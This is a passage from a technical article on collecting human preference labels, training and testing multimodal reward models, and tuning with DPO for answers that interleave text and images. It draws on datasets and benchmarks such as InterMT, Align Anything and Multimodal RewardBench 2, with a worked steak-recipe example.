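| Turn | Visual quality | The tongs melt into the grill |
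| Turn | Contextual coherence | The reply contradicts an earlier one |
| Turn | Text quality | The instructions ramble or repeat themselves |
| Conversation | Context awareness | The model suggests butter again after the user has ruled it out |
| Conversation | Helpfulness and completeness | The user never gets a usable recipe |
| Conversation | Crucial step recognition | The model explains plating before grilling |
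| Conversation | Image–text consistency | Several replies lack the pictures they need |
| Conversation | Style coherence | Photographs turn into cartoons halfway through |

A turn is one complete reply, so a recipe with six illustrated steps counts as a single turn, and turn-level scores do not show which picture was bad. The guidelines let annotators add scores for individual pictures when those scores differ, and this should be compulsory for long interleaved answers.

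The rules for missing pictures can produce misleading scores. If a reply contains no picture, annotators score the visual quality of any image the user supplied, so the model is rated on an image it didn't produce. If only one turn has a picture, style coherence gets the full 3 points by default. A "not applicable" option would keep these scores out of the training data.

Thirty full-time annotators scored the turns of two conversations and chose the better turn, then did the same for the complete conversations. A separate group reviewed the labels and sent inconsistent ones back. The preprint of *INTERMT* says the researchers also audited 20% of the data, while the conference version describes random checks of 5–10% by experts and the authors.

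Agreement between annotators ranged from 81% to 86% across the nine dimensions. These figures may be higher because annotators could withdraw pairs of nearly identical answers and highly subjective requests, such as creative writing, and because the review removed some of the remaining disagreement. Written feedback raised agreement further on the three dimensions where the team measured its effect: from 83.7% to 88.3% for crucial step recognition, from 82.8% to 87.2% for image–text consistency within a turn, and from 84.1% to 85.8% for visual quality. The paper's text gives the gain as 5 to 10 percentage points, but its own figures show gains of 1.7 to 4.6.

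### Attractive pictures and matching pictures

Separate scores are useful only if annotators can judge each quality separately. In InterMT, scores for image–text consistency correlate with scores for visual quality, with correlations as high as 0.81. Chen, Hong and colleagues conclude that people need to perceive each part clearly before they can judge how the parts fit together. This is plausible, since a picture with badly distorted tongs cannot show how to turn a steak.

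The two scores may also be correlated because annotators give attractive pictures higher match scores than they deserve. In the steak example, an annotator who liked the look of answer B might raise its match score from 2 to 3, and B would then win by 10 points to 9. A reward model trained on such scores would learn to overrate how well attractive pictures match the text. An organiser can test for this effect by having different people score the two qualities on a sample of answers. If the correlation falls sharply, annotators' impressions of one quality were influencing their scores for the other.

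In the conversation-level scores, helpfulness correlates with context awareness and with consistent pictures across the conversation. But even when each reply scores well on its own, the conversation can drift in style or omit a key step.

### Learning from turns or from whole conversations

Chen, Hong and colleagues trained reward models on both kinds of label, starting from vision-language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference between their scores:

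$$L_{\text{turn}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(r(y^{+}, z) - r(y^{-}, z)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{conversation}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(r(w^{+}, x_1) - r(w^{-}, x_1)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ converts a difference in scores into a probability. In the turn-level loss, $y^{+}$ and $y^{-}$ are the preferred and rejected replies after the same conversation history $z$. In the conversation-level loss, $w^{+}$ and $w^{-}$ are complete conversations that share only the seed question $x_1$.

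Reward models trained on turn-level labels matched people's preferences better than those trained on conversation-level labels. The formulas suggest this is because two replies to the same history differ only in what the model did, whereas two complete conversations also differ in the user's later questions. A single label for a whole conversation therefore combines many differences, and one conversation may win because the simulated user asked for something easier.

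Conversation-level labels are still worth collecting. Reward models trained on either conversation-level or turn-level labels could predict the other kind, but those trained on conversation-level labels transferred better. The team attributes this to people's overall aims staying stable while their preferences about a single reply depend on the moment.

In another experiment, the team trained on the first few turns of each conversation and tested on later ones, keeping the amount of data and computation constant. Accuracy improved as the training covered more turns, but the benefit was smaller for turns further ahead, so labels on two-turn conversations are a weak basis for judging the eighth turn. The team's released reward model, InterMT-Judge, agrees with people 75% of the time, somewhat less often than the annotators agree with each other.

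### Machine labels

Human labels for long conversations are expensive, so Chen, Hong and colleagues tested six commercial models as judges, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Averaged over the four dimensions for single turns, the models gave the same score as people between 61% and 67% of the time, depending on the model. Averaged over the five dimensions for whole conversations, the range was 51% to 57%.

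Even these figures overstate how well the models match human judgment. If annotators give most replies a 3 for text quality, a model can agree with them often by always answering 3. Correlation avoids this problem because it measures whether the model's scores rise and fall with the human ones. The average correlations were only 0.18 to 0.24 for turns and 0.09 to 0.19 for conversations. On image–text consistency across a conversation, agreement was between 5% and 30%, while random guessing among four scores would give 25%. Models that do worse than chance must be using the scale differently from people, and the team found that the models tended to score whole conversations too high.

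On preference pairs, the models did little better than chance, picking the human choice 50% to 54% of the time for single turns and 51% to 55% for conversations. Their advantage on single turns therefore disappeared. The models also favoured answers in certain positions, such as the first. Asking them for reasons hardly changed the results. They worked through the guidelines point by point instead of looking for what was wrong with the answer.

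These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and current models may do much better. An organiser can find out by having people label a few hundred pairs and checking how often the judge agrees with them, swapping the order of the answers in half the cases. The same models did much better at a narrower task, identifying which steps of a conversation mattered and whether the user's original request had been met. The best score was 4.38 out of 5, with GPT-4o grading against human reference answers and people reviewing its grades. A model could therefore show annotators which steps to focus on, even if it cannot be trusted to choose the better answer.

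### Turning written critiques into preference pairs

*Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) centres its method on written critiques. Its dataset has 200,000 items in eight tasks that combine text, images, audio and video. People and GPT-4o together label the text and image tasks. Every answer gets scores from 0 to 3 for following the request, obeying physical and logical rules, and giving enough information. Text-and-image answers also get scores for clarity, appearance and consistency between text and image. An annotator or a model then writes a critique of each answer's strengths and weaknesses and suggests improvements.

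The team adopted written critiques because people agreed less often when images were involved. Ten annotators compared 100 pairs from each task. They agreed on 73.2% of text-only pairs but on 62.7% of pairs in which both the requests and the answers combined text and images. With critiques, agreement rose to 68.3% on the text-and-image pairs but only to 74.1% on the text-only pairs.

A critique is not itself a preference pair, so the team converts it in four steps:

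1. Supervised tuning on the collected critiques produces a feedback model, which reads a request and an answer and writes a critique with suggestions.
2. The model that the team wants to improve answers a new request.
3. The feedback model criticises that answer, and the original model tries again with the suggestions in its prompt.
4. The second attempt becomes the preferred answer and the first attempt the rejected one.

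In the steak example, the critique of answer B would be that it needs a cooking time and an instruction to rest the meat. The new pair would then be two similar recipes that differ mainly in those instructions. This teaches the model something more specific than the original comparison with A, where the text favored one answer and the pictures favored the other. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) also shows the generator the critic's written comments but not which answer the critic preferred.

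The team tested the method on Chameleon-7B, which produces both text and images. They used a benchmark of 815 interleaved tasks scored by GPT-4, and the model's initial score was 1.63. The comparison covered DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older form of reinforcement learning that relies on a separate reward model.

| Training method | Pairs from bare choices | Pairs built from critiques |
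|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.65 | 1.70 |
| PPO | 1.35 | 1.78 |

Critiques helped in both cases, but the DPO difference of 0.05 is too small to trust much without repeated runs. The PPO result is more striking because training on bare choices left the model worse than it was at the start. A reward model trained on labels with 63% agreement may make many errors, which reinforcement learning then exploits. The paper's headline claim, an average improvement 5.83 times that of the baseline, is a ratio of two gains, so it becomes large whenever the baseline gain is close to zero. For this task, the better of the two results is a 9% rise over the starting score.

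The weak point in the procedure is step 4, which assumes that the second attempt is better. On held-out text-and-image requests, GPT-4o preferred the revised answer 67.2% of the time. If the training requests are similar, up to a third of the pairs could label the revised answer as better when it isn't. Having a person or a tested judge compare the two attempts would remove some of these errors. The procedure also needs the trained feedback model, since revisions won only 41.8% of the time when the original model criticised its own answers.

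### Spending a labelling budget

InterMT's scheme requires 25 scores for a five-turn conversation, or 50 for a pair, whereas a simple vote takes one click. Few organisers have the resources to collect that many scores for every pair. A reasonable compromise is to record which answer annotators prefer and how strongly for every pair, add separate scores for text and pictures when one answer has the better text and the other the better pictures, and collect written critiques for a smaller set. Ji and colleagues found that feedback models trained on a quarter to three quarters of the critiques still produced more useful pairs than choices alone did.

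The number of annotators per pair should depend on the question. *TASTE* (2026), which collects designers' preferences on nine qualities of graphic design, notes that the picture-preference datasets HPSv2 and HPSv3 used one annotator for each training pair. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) instead gathered about 15 ratings for each of its 5,000 images, because it aimed to predict what particular people like. In the steak example, several annotators could reasonably disagree about which pictures are more appealing, and averaging their votes is informative. Whether the vegetables need a cooking time depends on cooking knowledge, so one person who can cook is a better judge of it than ten who cannot. Expertise matters most for labels that will serve as a standard for others. Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) used expert annotators for all of *Multimodal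 RewardBench 2*, which tests reward models on 1,000 pairs per task.

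## Training and testing reward models

Human labels cover only the answers that annotators compared, but tuning keeps producing new ones, so a reward model uses those labels to learn to score new answers. Reward models must generalize further to score interleaved answers, because they have been trained almost entirely on plain text, single images and short videos.

### From comparisons to scores

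The Bradley–Terry model, which InterMT's developers used, is the standard way to turn comparisons into scores. With $r(x,y)$ as the score of answer $y$ to request $x$, it assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_A)}}{e^{r(x,y_A)} + e^{r(x,y_B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

If A and B have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. A has a 73% chance if its score is 1 higher than B's, and a 95% chance if it is 3 higher. Training minimises $-\log P$ over the recorded choices, where $P$ is the probability the model assigns to each choice. If seven out of ten annotators prefer steak recipe A, the loss is lowest when A's score is about 0.85 higher than B's.

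Only differences between the scores of answers to the same request matter, because adding 10 to all of them changes none of the probabilities. A score of 4 therefore does not mean that an answer is good, and scores for different requests are not strictly comparable. GRPO avoids the problem by comparing answers to the same request, but a rule such as "discard everything below 4" needs checking against human judgments first.

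*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that the formula also assumes people judge each answer independently of the one it is compared with. People may not do this with interleaved answers. An annotator might prefer recipe A to B for its instructions, B to C for its pictures, and C to A because its pictures match its steps. No set of scores can represent all three preferences.

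### A number or a written verdict

*MSRL* (2026) divides multimodal reward models into discriminative ones, which output a number, and generative ones, which output a written judgment. Developers usually build both kinds from a vision-language model.

A discriminative reward model has an extra layer that produces the score. It can score an answer in one pass without comparing it with another answer, but it doesn't explain the score. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, this layer computes the score from the internal state of Qwen3.6-27B after the model has processed the request and the picture. The developers randomly changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training pictures and added noise so that the score would depend less on such details.

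A generative reward model typically reads two answers, writes a comparison and picks the better one. Developers can inspect the comparison, although the stated reason may not be what determined the verdict. This approach also takes more computation. Comparing every pair among eight answers to one request takes 28 comparisons, or 56 if the model judges each pair in both orders, while a discriminative reward model needs only eight scores.

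Having a generative model score answers one at a time reduces computation but produces many ties. *VIEScore2* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.6-terra gave both pictures the same score in 285 of 1,000 pairs. Its accuracy was 61.4%, with ties counted as half correct. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-8B picked the preferred picture in 59.4% of pairs when shown both, but in only 26.5% when it scored each alone. The paper also gives 58.0% for separate scoring, apparently with ties counted as half correct, so most of the drop seems to come from ties rather than wrong choices. In GRPO, tied scores give the model no signal about which answer is better.

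### How UnifiedReward and Omni-Reward learn

Two projects have tried to cover many kinds of output with one reward model. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) describes UnifiedReward. *Omni-Reward* describes a larger dataset and two reward models trained on it.

| Training data | UnifiedReward | Omni-Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only answers | None | 74,000 |
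| Text answers about images | 50,000 | 161,000 |
| Generated images | 69,000 | 70,000 |
| Generated videos and answers about videos | 118,000 | 12,000 |
| Interleaved answers | None | None |
| Total | 236,000 samples | 317,000 pairs |

UnifiedReward is generative and does not use the Bradley–Terry loss. Its developers fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, to write either a score or a sentence naming the better item. The loss covers only this written judgment. Where the original datasets included reasons, the developers kept them so that the model would learn to explain its judgments. They also kept each dataset's scoring scale, so a score can be interpreted only with the instructions that go with it.

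Training on several tasks together improved accuracy on each. A version trained only on generated images picked the better image 64.0% of the time on GenAI-Bench, compared with 70.9% for the full model. To rule out longer training as the cause, Wang, Zang and colleagues trained the image-only version for as many steps as the full model, and it reached 65.0%. They conclude that more training data does not explain the gain either, but this control only repeated the same examples, so the gain could still come from more varied data rather than any special link between the tasks.

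In another experiment, they held the video-generation data at 10,000 samples and raised each of the other three kinds from 10,000 to 30,000. Accuracy on generated videos fell from 71.5% to 69.8%, then rose to 72.9% when the video-generation data also reached 30,000. A small set of interleaved pairs, such as a few thousand recipe comparisons, could be outweighed by the other data in the same way unless the developer samples it more often.

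Omni-Reward's main model is discriminative. Its developers started from MiniCPM-o-2.6, froze the parts that process images and sound, and trained the language model and a scoring layer with the Bradley–Terry loss. Generated pictures do not fit easily into a model built to write text. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) explains that Omni-Reward reverses the usual order, giving the picture as input and treating the user's request as the output to be scored. *DT2IT-MRM* instead gives the model the request and both pictures, and trains it to state which picture is better.

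The distinctive part of Omni-Reward is its 69,000 pairs with free-form criteria. For each existing pair of answers, GPT-4o wrote a criterion that a user might have and that would favour one of the two. Three other models then checked that the label followed from the criterion. The reward model receives the criterion as an instruction, so its scores can change with the criterion.

The second Omni-Reward model is generative and was trained with GRPO on only 10,000 pairs. It wrote an explanation and a verdict for each pair, and received a reward when the verdict matched the label. On the project's own benchmark of 3,725 pairs, it chose correctly 69.7% of the time with ties excluded, compared with 73.7% for the discriminative model. On generated images, however, the generative model scored 71.2% and the discriminative model 67.1%. HPSv2, an older and much smaller scorer made only for generated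 images, beat both with 73.7%. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to choosing a reward model for one kind of output.

The developers also trained versions on parts of the data. These scores come from a harder test that includes ties.

| Training data | Text-only answers | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 61.4 | 47.4 |
| Text-only pairs | 74.3 | 45.4 |
| Generated images and videos | 52.3 | 58.9 |
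| Everything except the free-form criteria | 54.9 | 59.1 |
| Everything | 75.3 | 58.4 |

Training the reward model to judge text did not help it judge images, and training it to judge images made it worse at judging text. A reward model for recipes therefore needs both kinds of data. The free-form criteria greatly improved the scores for text but did not improve those for generated images.

Neither project trained or tested its models on interleaved answers. A developer could use either project's models to score each picture against the step beside it, or use Omni-Reward to score the text. But neither project's models were trained to detect inconsistencies between pictures, such as the steak changing cut between the second and the fifth.

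### Testing judges against people

Multimodal RewardBench 2 includes interleaved answers. Hu and colleagues collected 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: making images from text, editing images, writing interleaved answers, and solving visual problems with reasoning that may include sketches. The requests came from 21 sources and the answers from 23 models and agents.

For the first three tasks, nine vision-language models judged every pair in both orders. The team discarded a pair as too easy if at least 90% of these verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators then compared each remaining pair without knowing which model had produced which answer. The team removed pairs whose ratings differed widely, averaged close to neutral, or had no majority. About half of the 5,900 annotated pairs remained.

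The reasoning task has correct answers, so the team built its pairs differently. The preferred response had to reach the right answer through reasoning that all three annotators accepted. The rejected response either got the answer wrong or reached the right answer through reasoning that all three rejected.

To test a judge, the team shows it every pair in both orders and counts each verdict separately. A judge that always picks the first answer therefore scores 50%. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human choice. MJ1 is a later judge, described in *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026).

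| Judge | Text to image | Image editing | Interleaved answers | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 |
| MJ1 | 80.2 | 78.1 | 73.5 | 76.4 |

People agreed with each other over 90% of the time, and 95.2% on interleaved answers. Agreement was high partly because the team had already removed the disputed pairs. Ji and colleagues' annotators agreed far less often on unfiltered text-and-image pairs. On the benchmark, the best judges miss about a quarter of the cases in which people clearly prefer one answer.

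The first filter also removed pairs on which the nine judges agreed, before any person had looked at them. This may have hidden errors that nearly every judge makes, which a model in training could exploit.

Small differences in the table mean little. With 1,000 pairs, a score near 75% has a margin of error of almost 3 points either way, so the top three judges of interleaved answers could be equally good. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) had the same problem on the reasoning task, where it would have needed 3.5 times as many pairs to distinguish its own reward model from GPT-4o.

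Specialised reward models did worse than large general judges on pictures made from text. The version of UnifiedReward built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 59.8%, compared with 50.4% for the same base model without preference training. Qwen3-VL-32B reached 64.1% with a prompt alone. Hu and colleagues suggest that many reward models were trained on the output of older image generators and judge newer pictures poorly. On edits to single images, however, a specialised model called EditReward matched Qwen3-VL-32B.

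### Newer judges and the gap for interleaved answers

Kumar and colleagues trained MJ1 from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, raising its score on interleaved answers from 57.3% to 73.5% without using any interleaved training data. Their 70,000 examples covered only single pictures, edits and text answers about images. MJ1 has the highest average on the benchmark, 77.0% compared with 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, but the interleaved task is its weakest.

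MJ1 first describes the pictures, then lists the claims each answer makes, checks those claims against its descriptions, applies the criteria for the task, and gives two different scores. The order matters because vision-language models attend less to images as their own text gets longer. For the steak recipe, MJ1 would describe a whole head of broccoli before summarizing a step that calls for florets.

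Kumar and colleagues trained MJ1 with one reward for matching the human label and another for reversing its verdict when the two answers were swapped. Before they added the second reward, the model chose the first answer about twice as often as the second, although the correct labels were balanced. Afterwards, it chose the two nearly equally often.

Most other results from 2026 concern single pictures. *AutoRubric-T2I* reports that Gemini-3-Flash scored 70.8% on the text-to-image pairs. *RubricRM* (2026) trains separate reward models for image generation and image editing, both of which write their own criteria. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) describes a successor to UnifiedReward that adapts its criteria to each request but covers only generated images and videos.

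Hu and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that they knew of no evaluator made specifically for interleaved output. Two models come close: InterMT's judge, which was built for conversations, and a scorer that Feng and colleagues trained on human ratings, which was built for replies with one picture. *InterleaveThinker* (2026) trains agents that direct an image generator through an interleaved answer. It rewards single steps rather than whole answers because a full answer may need more than 25 calls to the generator. *UniGRPO*, which its developers call a first step towards reinforcement learning for interleaved generation, used an existing reward model.

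A developer can instead adapt a general judge by writing better criteria for it. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) generates five candidate rubrics, or lists of criteria, from each labelled pair. It revises or drops any rubric that fails to reproduce the human choice, then adds the surviving criteria to the judge's prompt. This needs far fewer labels than training a reward model, and a few hundred comparisons of recipes might be enough to try it.

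### Two answers from the same model

All the answers in a GRPO group come from one model, so a reward model used for tuning has to distinguish answers with similar strengths and faults. More than half of the benchmark's pairs are of this kind, and judges do worse on them. These results are for interleaved answers.

| Judge | Both answers from one model | Answers from different models |
|---|---|---|
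| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.8 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.7 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.4 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 66.7 | 76.4 |

When the two answers in a pair come from different models, one model is often better, and the three leading judges identify it equally well. Gemini 3 Pro's small lead comes entirely from pairs in which both answers come from the same model. The left-hand column is the relevant one for tuning.

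Even that column probably overstates how well a judge would compare sampled recipes, because the benchmark keeps only pairs with a clear human preference, while a group of eight sampled recipes will include several that differ very little. The benchmark's interleaved answers also came from two Gemini image models and from agents that combine GPT models with separate image tools, so a judge might do better or worse on the mistakes of an open model such as BAGEL.

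Asking a judge several times barely improves its accuracy. With a majority vote over nine verdicts per pair, the accuracy of the GPT and Gemini judges rose by about one percentage point, and Qwen3-VL did not improve. A majority vote removes random errors, so most of the judges' errors must be consistent.

### Judges that favour images and plausible text

In some of the reasoning pairs, only one response has images. GPT-5 agreed with the annotators 88.2% of the time when they preferred the response with images, but only 38.9% of the time, which is worse than chance, when they preferred the one without. That is a gap of 49.3 points. Hu and colleagues report gaps of 27.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.9 for Gemini 3 Pro, although their detailed figures for Gemini 3 Pro imply about 16.

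This bias is a particular risk for unified models, which must learn when a picture is useful. If a user asks how long to rest a steak, one sentence is enough. GPT-5, used as the reward model, might still score a reply higher if it included a picture of a resting steak, and the tuned model would learn to add pictures to every reply. The test covered only reasoning problems, so a developer would need to measure the effect on ordinary requests.

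Text can mislead judges too. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer. The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when they came without an explanation, but only 29.7% when the same answers came with a plausible one. They also accepted more of the correct answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points. The explanations mostly made the judges more lenient, without changing how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones.

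If every answer in a group comes with an explanation, a judge that is equally lenient toward all of them still ranks them in the same order. Leniency does harm when some answers include more explanation than others. For example, a judge might accept a picture of raw broccoli because the recipe confidently describes "evenly browned florets", and training would then reward the confident description. Two of the newest judges in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not become more lenient on the main test, though GPT-5.6 Luna did on a second dataset.

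Answer length can distort scores in a similar way. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* reports that several of its models' scores on the safety and bias part of an earlier benchmark reflected only the length of the answers.

### Best-of-N selection

The simplest use of a reward model, best-of-N selection, involves no training. The generator produces N answers to a request, and the user sees only the one the reward model picks. The improvement over a randomly chosen answer shows how useful the reward model's choices are.

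Hu and colleagues tested seven judges in this way, using one existing benchmark for each of their four tasks and two generators per benchmark. For every request, the generator produced eight answers and the judge picked one through a knockout tournament of seven comparisons. The judges' accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 correlated above 0.8 with the quality of the selected answers for all four tasks and both generators. With GPT-5 as the judge, the image generator FLUX improved from 73% to 79% on GenAI-Bench, and GPT-4o improved from 32% to 45% on a set of visual reasoning problems.

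For the interleaved test, the team removed the benchmark pairs that came from the same source as the test requests, which makes the result more convincing. But with only seven judges, a single measured correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.97. The conclusion therefore depends on the same pattern appearing in all eight settings.

A judge needs only modest accuracy to produce these gains. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 72.8% of pairs from one model. A judge with that accuracy would pick the best of eight recipes in a three-round knockout about 39% of the time if its errors are independent, compared with 12.5% for a random choice.

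A reward model that fails this test is not worth training on, but passing does not guarantee success in training. Best-of-eight selection chooses only among answers the generative model already gives, whereas training can produce new kinds of answer that exploit the reward model's errors, so other checks are still needed.

### Choosing and checking a reward model

The choice of reward model depends first on what the reward has to cover. If training is meant to change only the pictures, a discriminative scorer trained on recent images may be enough, combined with a check that the pictures match the text. A reward for the whole answer currently calls for a strong general judge or a trained one like MJ1, because the models that need less compute have not been trained to evaluate a sequence of steps and pictures.

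UnifiedReward takes about one second to give a direct judgment and three seconds to give one with a short reason. For 1,000 requests with eight answers each, scoring every answer separately without reasons would take a little over two hours on one copy of the model. Comparing all pairs in both orders, with reasons, would take about 47 hours. Comparing each answer with one fixed reference answer, also in both orders and with reasons, would take about 13 hours, but it gives less information about how answers compare with each other when they all beat the reference or all lose to it.

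The developer should then test the candidate judges against human labels on pairs of answers from the model about to be tuned, presenting each pair in both orders. At 70% accuracy, 400 pairs give a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. The developer should keep disputed pairs in the set and mark them as disputed, because such pairs will also appear in training. The developer should also measure accuracy separately on pairs where the better answer is shorter or has fewer pictures. A judge that does much worse on those pairs is biased towards length or pictures.

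Testing a reward model on controlled changes to good answers can reveal faults that an average score hides. The score of a steak recipe should fall if a tester swaps the third and fifth pictures, replaces the fourth with a picture of chicken, or adds one that illustrates nothing in the recipe. It should barely change if the tester slightly brightens every picture. Kumar and colleagues ran a harsher version of this test on their untrained model, replacing the images with blank ones or with images from other examples. Accuracy fell close to chance in both cases, as it should, because a judge that still scores well without the real pictures is relying on the text.

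A final test is to run best-of-eight selection on a few hundred new requests and have people compare each selected answer with a randomly chosen one from the same eight. If people do not clearly prefer the selected answers, training on that reward is unlikely to help. During training, the reward cannot be used to measure progress. In *AlphaGRPO*, Huang, Wu and colleagues reward a unified model with automatically written checklists and judge the method by its gains on outside benchmarks, not by the reward it reaches. They found that the checklists worked better on those benchmarks than trained reward models did.

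## Tuning directly on preference pairs

A developer who has preference pairs can tune a model on them with DPO, without first training a reward model. DPO scores each answer by how much its probability has changed since tuning began.

### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Reinforcement learning from preferences usually looks for a model $\pi$ that earns a high reward $r$ while staying close to the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

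$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. For any fixed reward, the problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. With $\beta$ at 0.1, if one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is about 2.7 times what it was under the reference model. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical.

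Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, avoided that sum by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between two rewards for the same request matters. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model being tuned, $\pi_\theta$, gives the DPO loss for a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$:

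$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Each logarithm is an answer's log-ratio, and $\beta$ times their difference is the margin. When training starts, the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is ln 2 (about 0.693). Updates shrink as the margin grows, so pairs the model already ranks correctly have little further effect. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, their text model degenerated.

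Training needs only the probabilities of two stored answers under the model being trained and the reference model, and the developer can compute the reference model's probabilities in advance. The stored answers should ideally come from the reference model. If they came from other models, as InterMT's did, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first tuning the reference model on the preferred answers.

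### Interleaved answers made of tokens

If a model produces both text and pictures as tokens, the log-ratio of an interleaved answer is a sum over all of them:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{text}} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)} \;+\; \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{image}} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid y_{<j},x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid y_{<j},x)}$$

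The rest of the loss stays the same. As in supervised tuning, image terms far outnumber text terms. For example, a recipe with 400 text tokens and six pictures of 1,024 tokens each has about 15 image terms for every text term.

Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, measured the effect of this imbalance in Janus-Pro, which uses 576 tokens per picture. They ran DPO on two separate tasks, answering questions about pictures and generating pictures from captions. The gradient from the generation pairs was about 14 times larger than that from the question-answering pairs in the 7-billion-parameter model, and 11 times larger in the 1-billion-parameter model. Wei and colleagues found the opposite imbalance on most tasks in Emu2.

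### When pictures have no token probabilities

For a model that makes pictures by flow matching, the exact probability of a picture takes too much computation. Diffusion-DPO replaces it with a test of how well the model can remove noise from the picture. Its developers designed it for diffusion models, which also generate pictures by gradually removing noise. The training procedure adds a random amount of noise to each stored picture, and both the tuned model and the reference model try to undo it. If $e_\theta$ and $e_{\text{ref}}$ are their squared errors, the loss is

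$$L = -\log\sigma\Big(\kappa_t\big[\,(e_{\text{ref}}(x^+) - e_\theta(x^+)) - (e_{\text{ref}}(x^-) - e_\theta(x^-))\,\big]\Big)$$

Each inner bracket measures how much the tuned model has improved on the reference model for that picture. The factor $\kappa_t$ combines $\beta$, the number of denoising steps and a weight for the noise level, as in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025). In a flow-matching model, the error is measured on the predicted velocity.

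This loss relies on several approximations, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives in detail. The method applies the preference to the whole path from noise to picture, although people judged only the finished picture. The exact loss would then average over all the paths by which the tuned model could have reached that picture, but those paths generally have no formula. Diffusion-DPO instead adds noise to the finished picture. D3PO, a related method described in *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), uses noisy pictures from the model's own generation process.

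The method also moves the average outside the logarithm, which gives an upper bound on the path-level loss. Lowering the bound usually helps, but the loss itself may not fall by the same amount. Finally, the method uses one random noise level in place of all the steps, and the denoising error in place of a step's log-probability.

In an interleaved answer, the developer can add this image term to the ordinary log-ratio of the text. The text term is exact, while the image term is a noisy estimate on a different scale. The developer has to choose how much weight to give the images, as with tokens.

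### One label for text and pictures

Suppose DPO training is partway through when it reaches the two steak recipes that an annotator compared earlier. The annotator preferred A, which had better instructions, although B had better pictures. The log-ratios at this point are as follows.

| Answer | Text | Images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | +2 | +6 | +8 |
| B (rejected) | −1 | +8 | +7 |
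| Difference | +3 | −2 | +1 |

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 and the loss is 0.644, a little below its starting value of 0.693. The text alone would have a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.554. The images alone would have a margin of −0.2 and a loss of 0.798, which is worse than before training. The total does not show that the text log-ratios favour the preferred answer while the image log-ratios favour the rejected one.

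The label also doesn't show whether the image log-ratios are a problem. In this pair, B has better pictures, so the model was right to move towards them, but the next update will make them less likely, along with B's faulty instructions, and make A's melted tongs more likely. If A had the better pictures instead, the label, log-ratios and update would all be the same, but the model would be learning to favour the worse pictures, and the total loss would barely reveal it.

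### Separating the preferences

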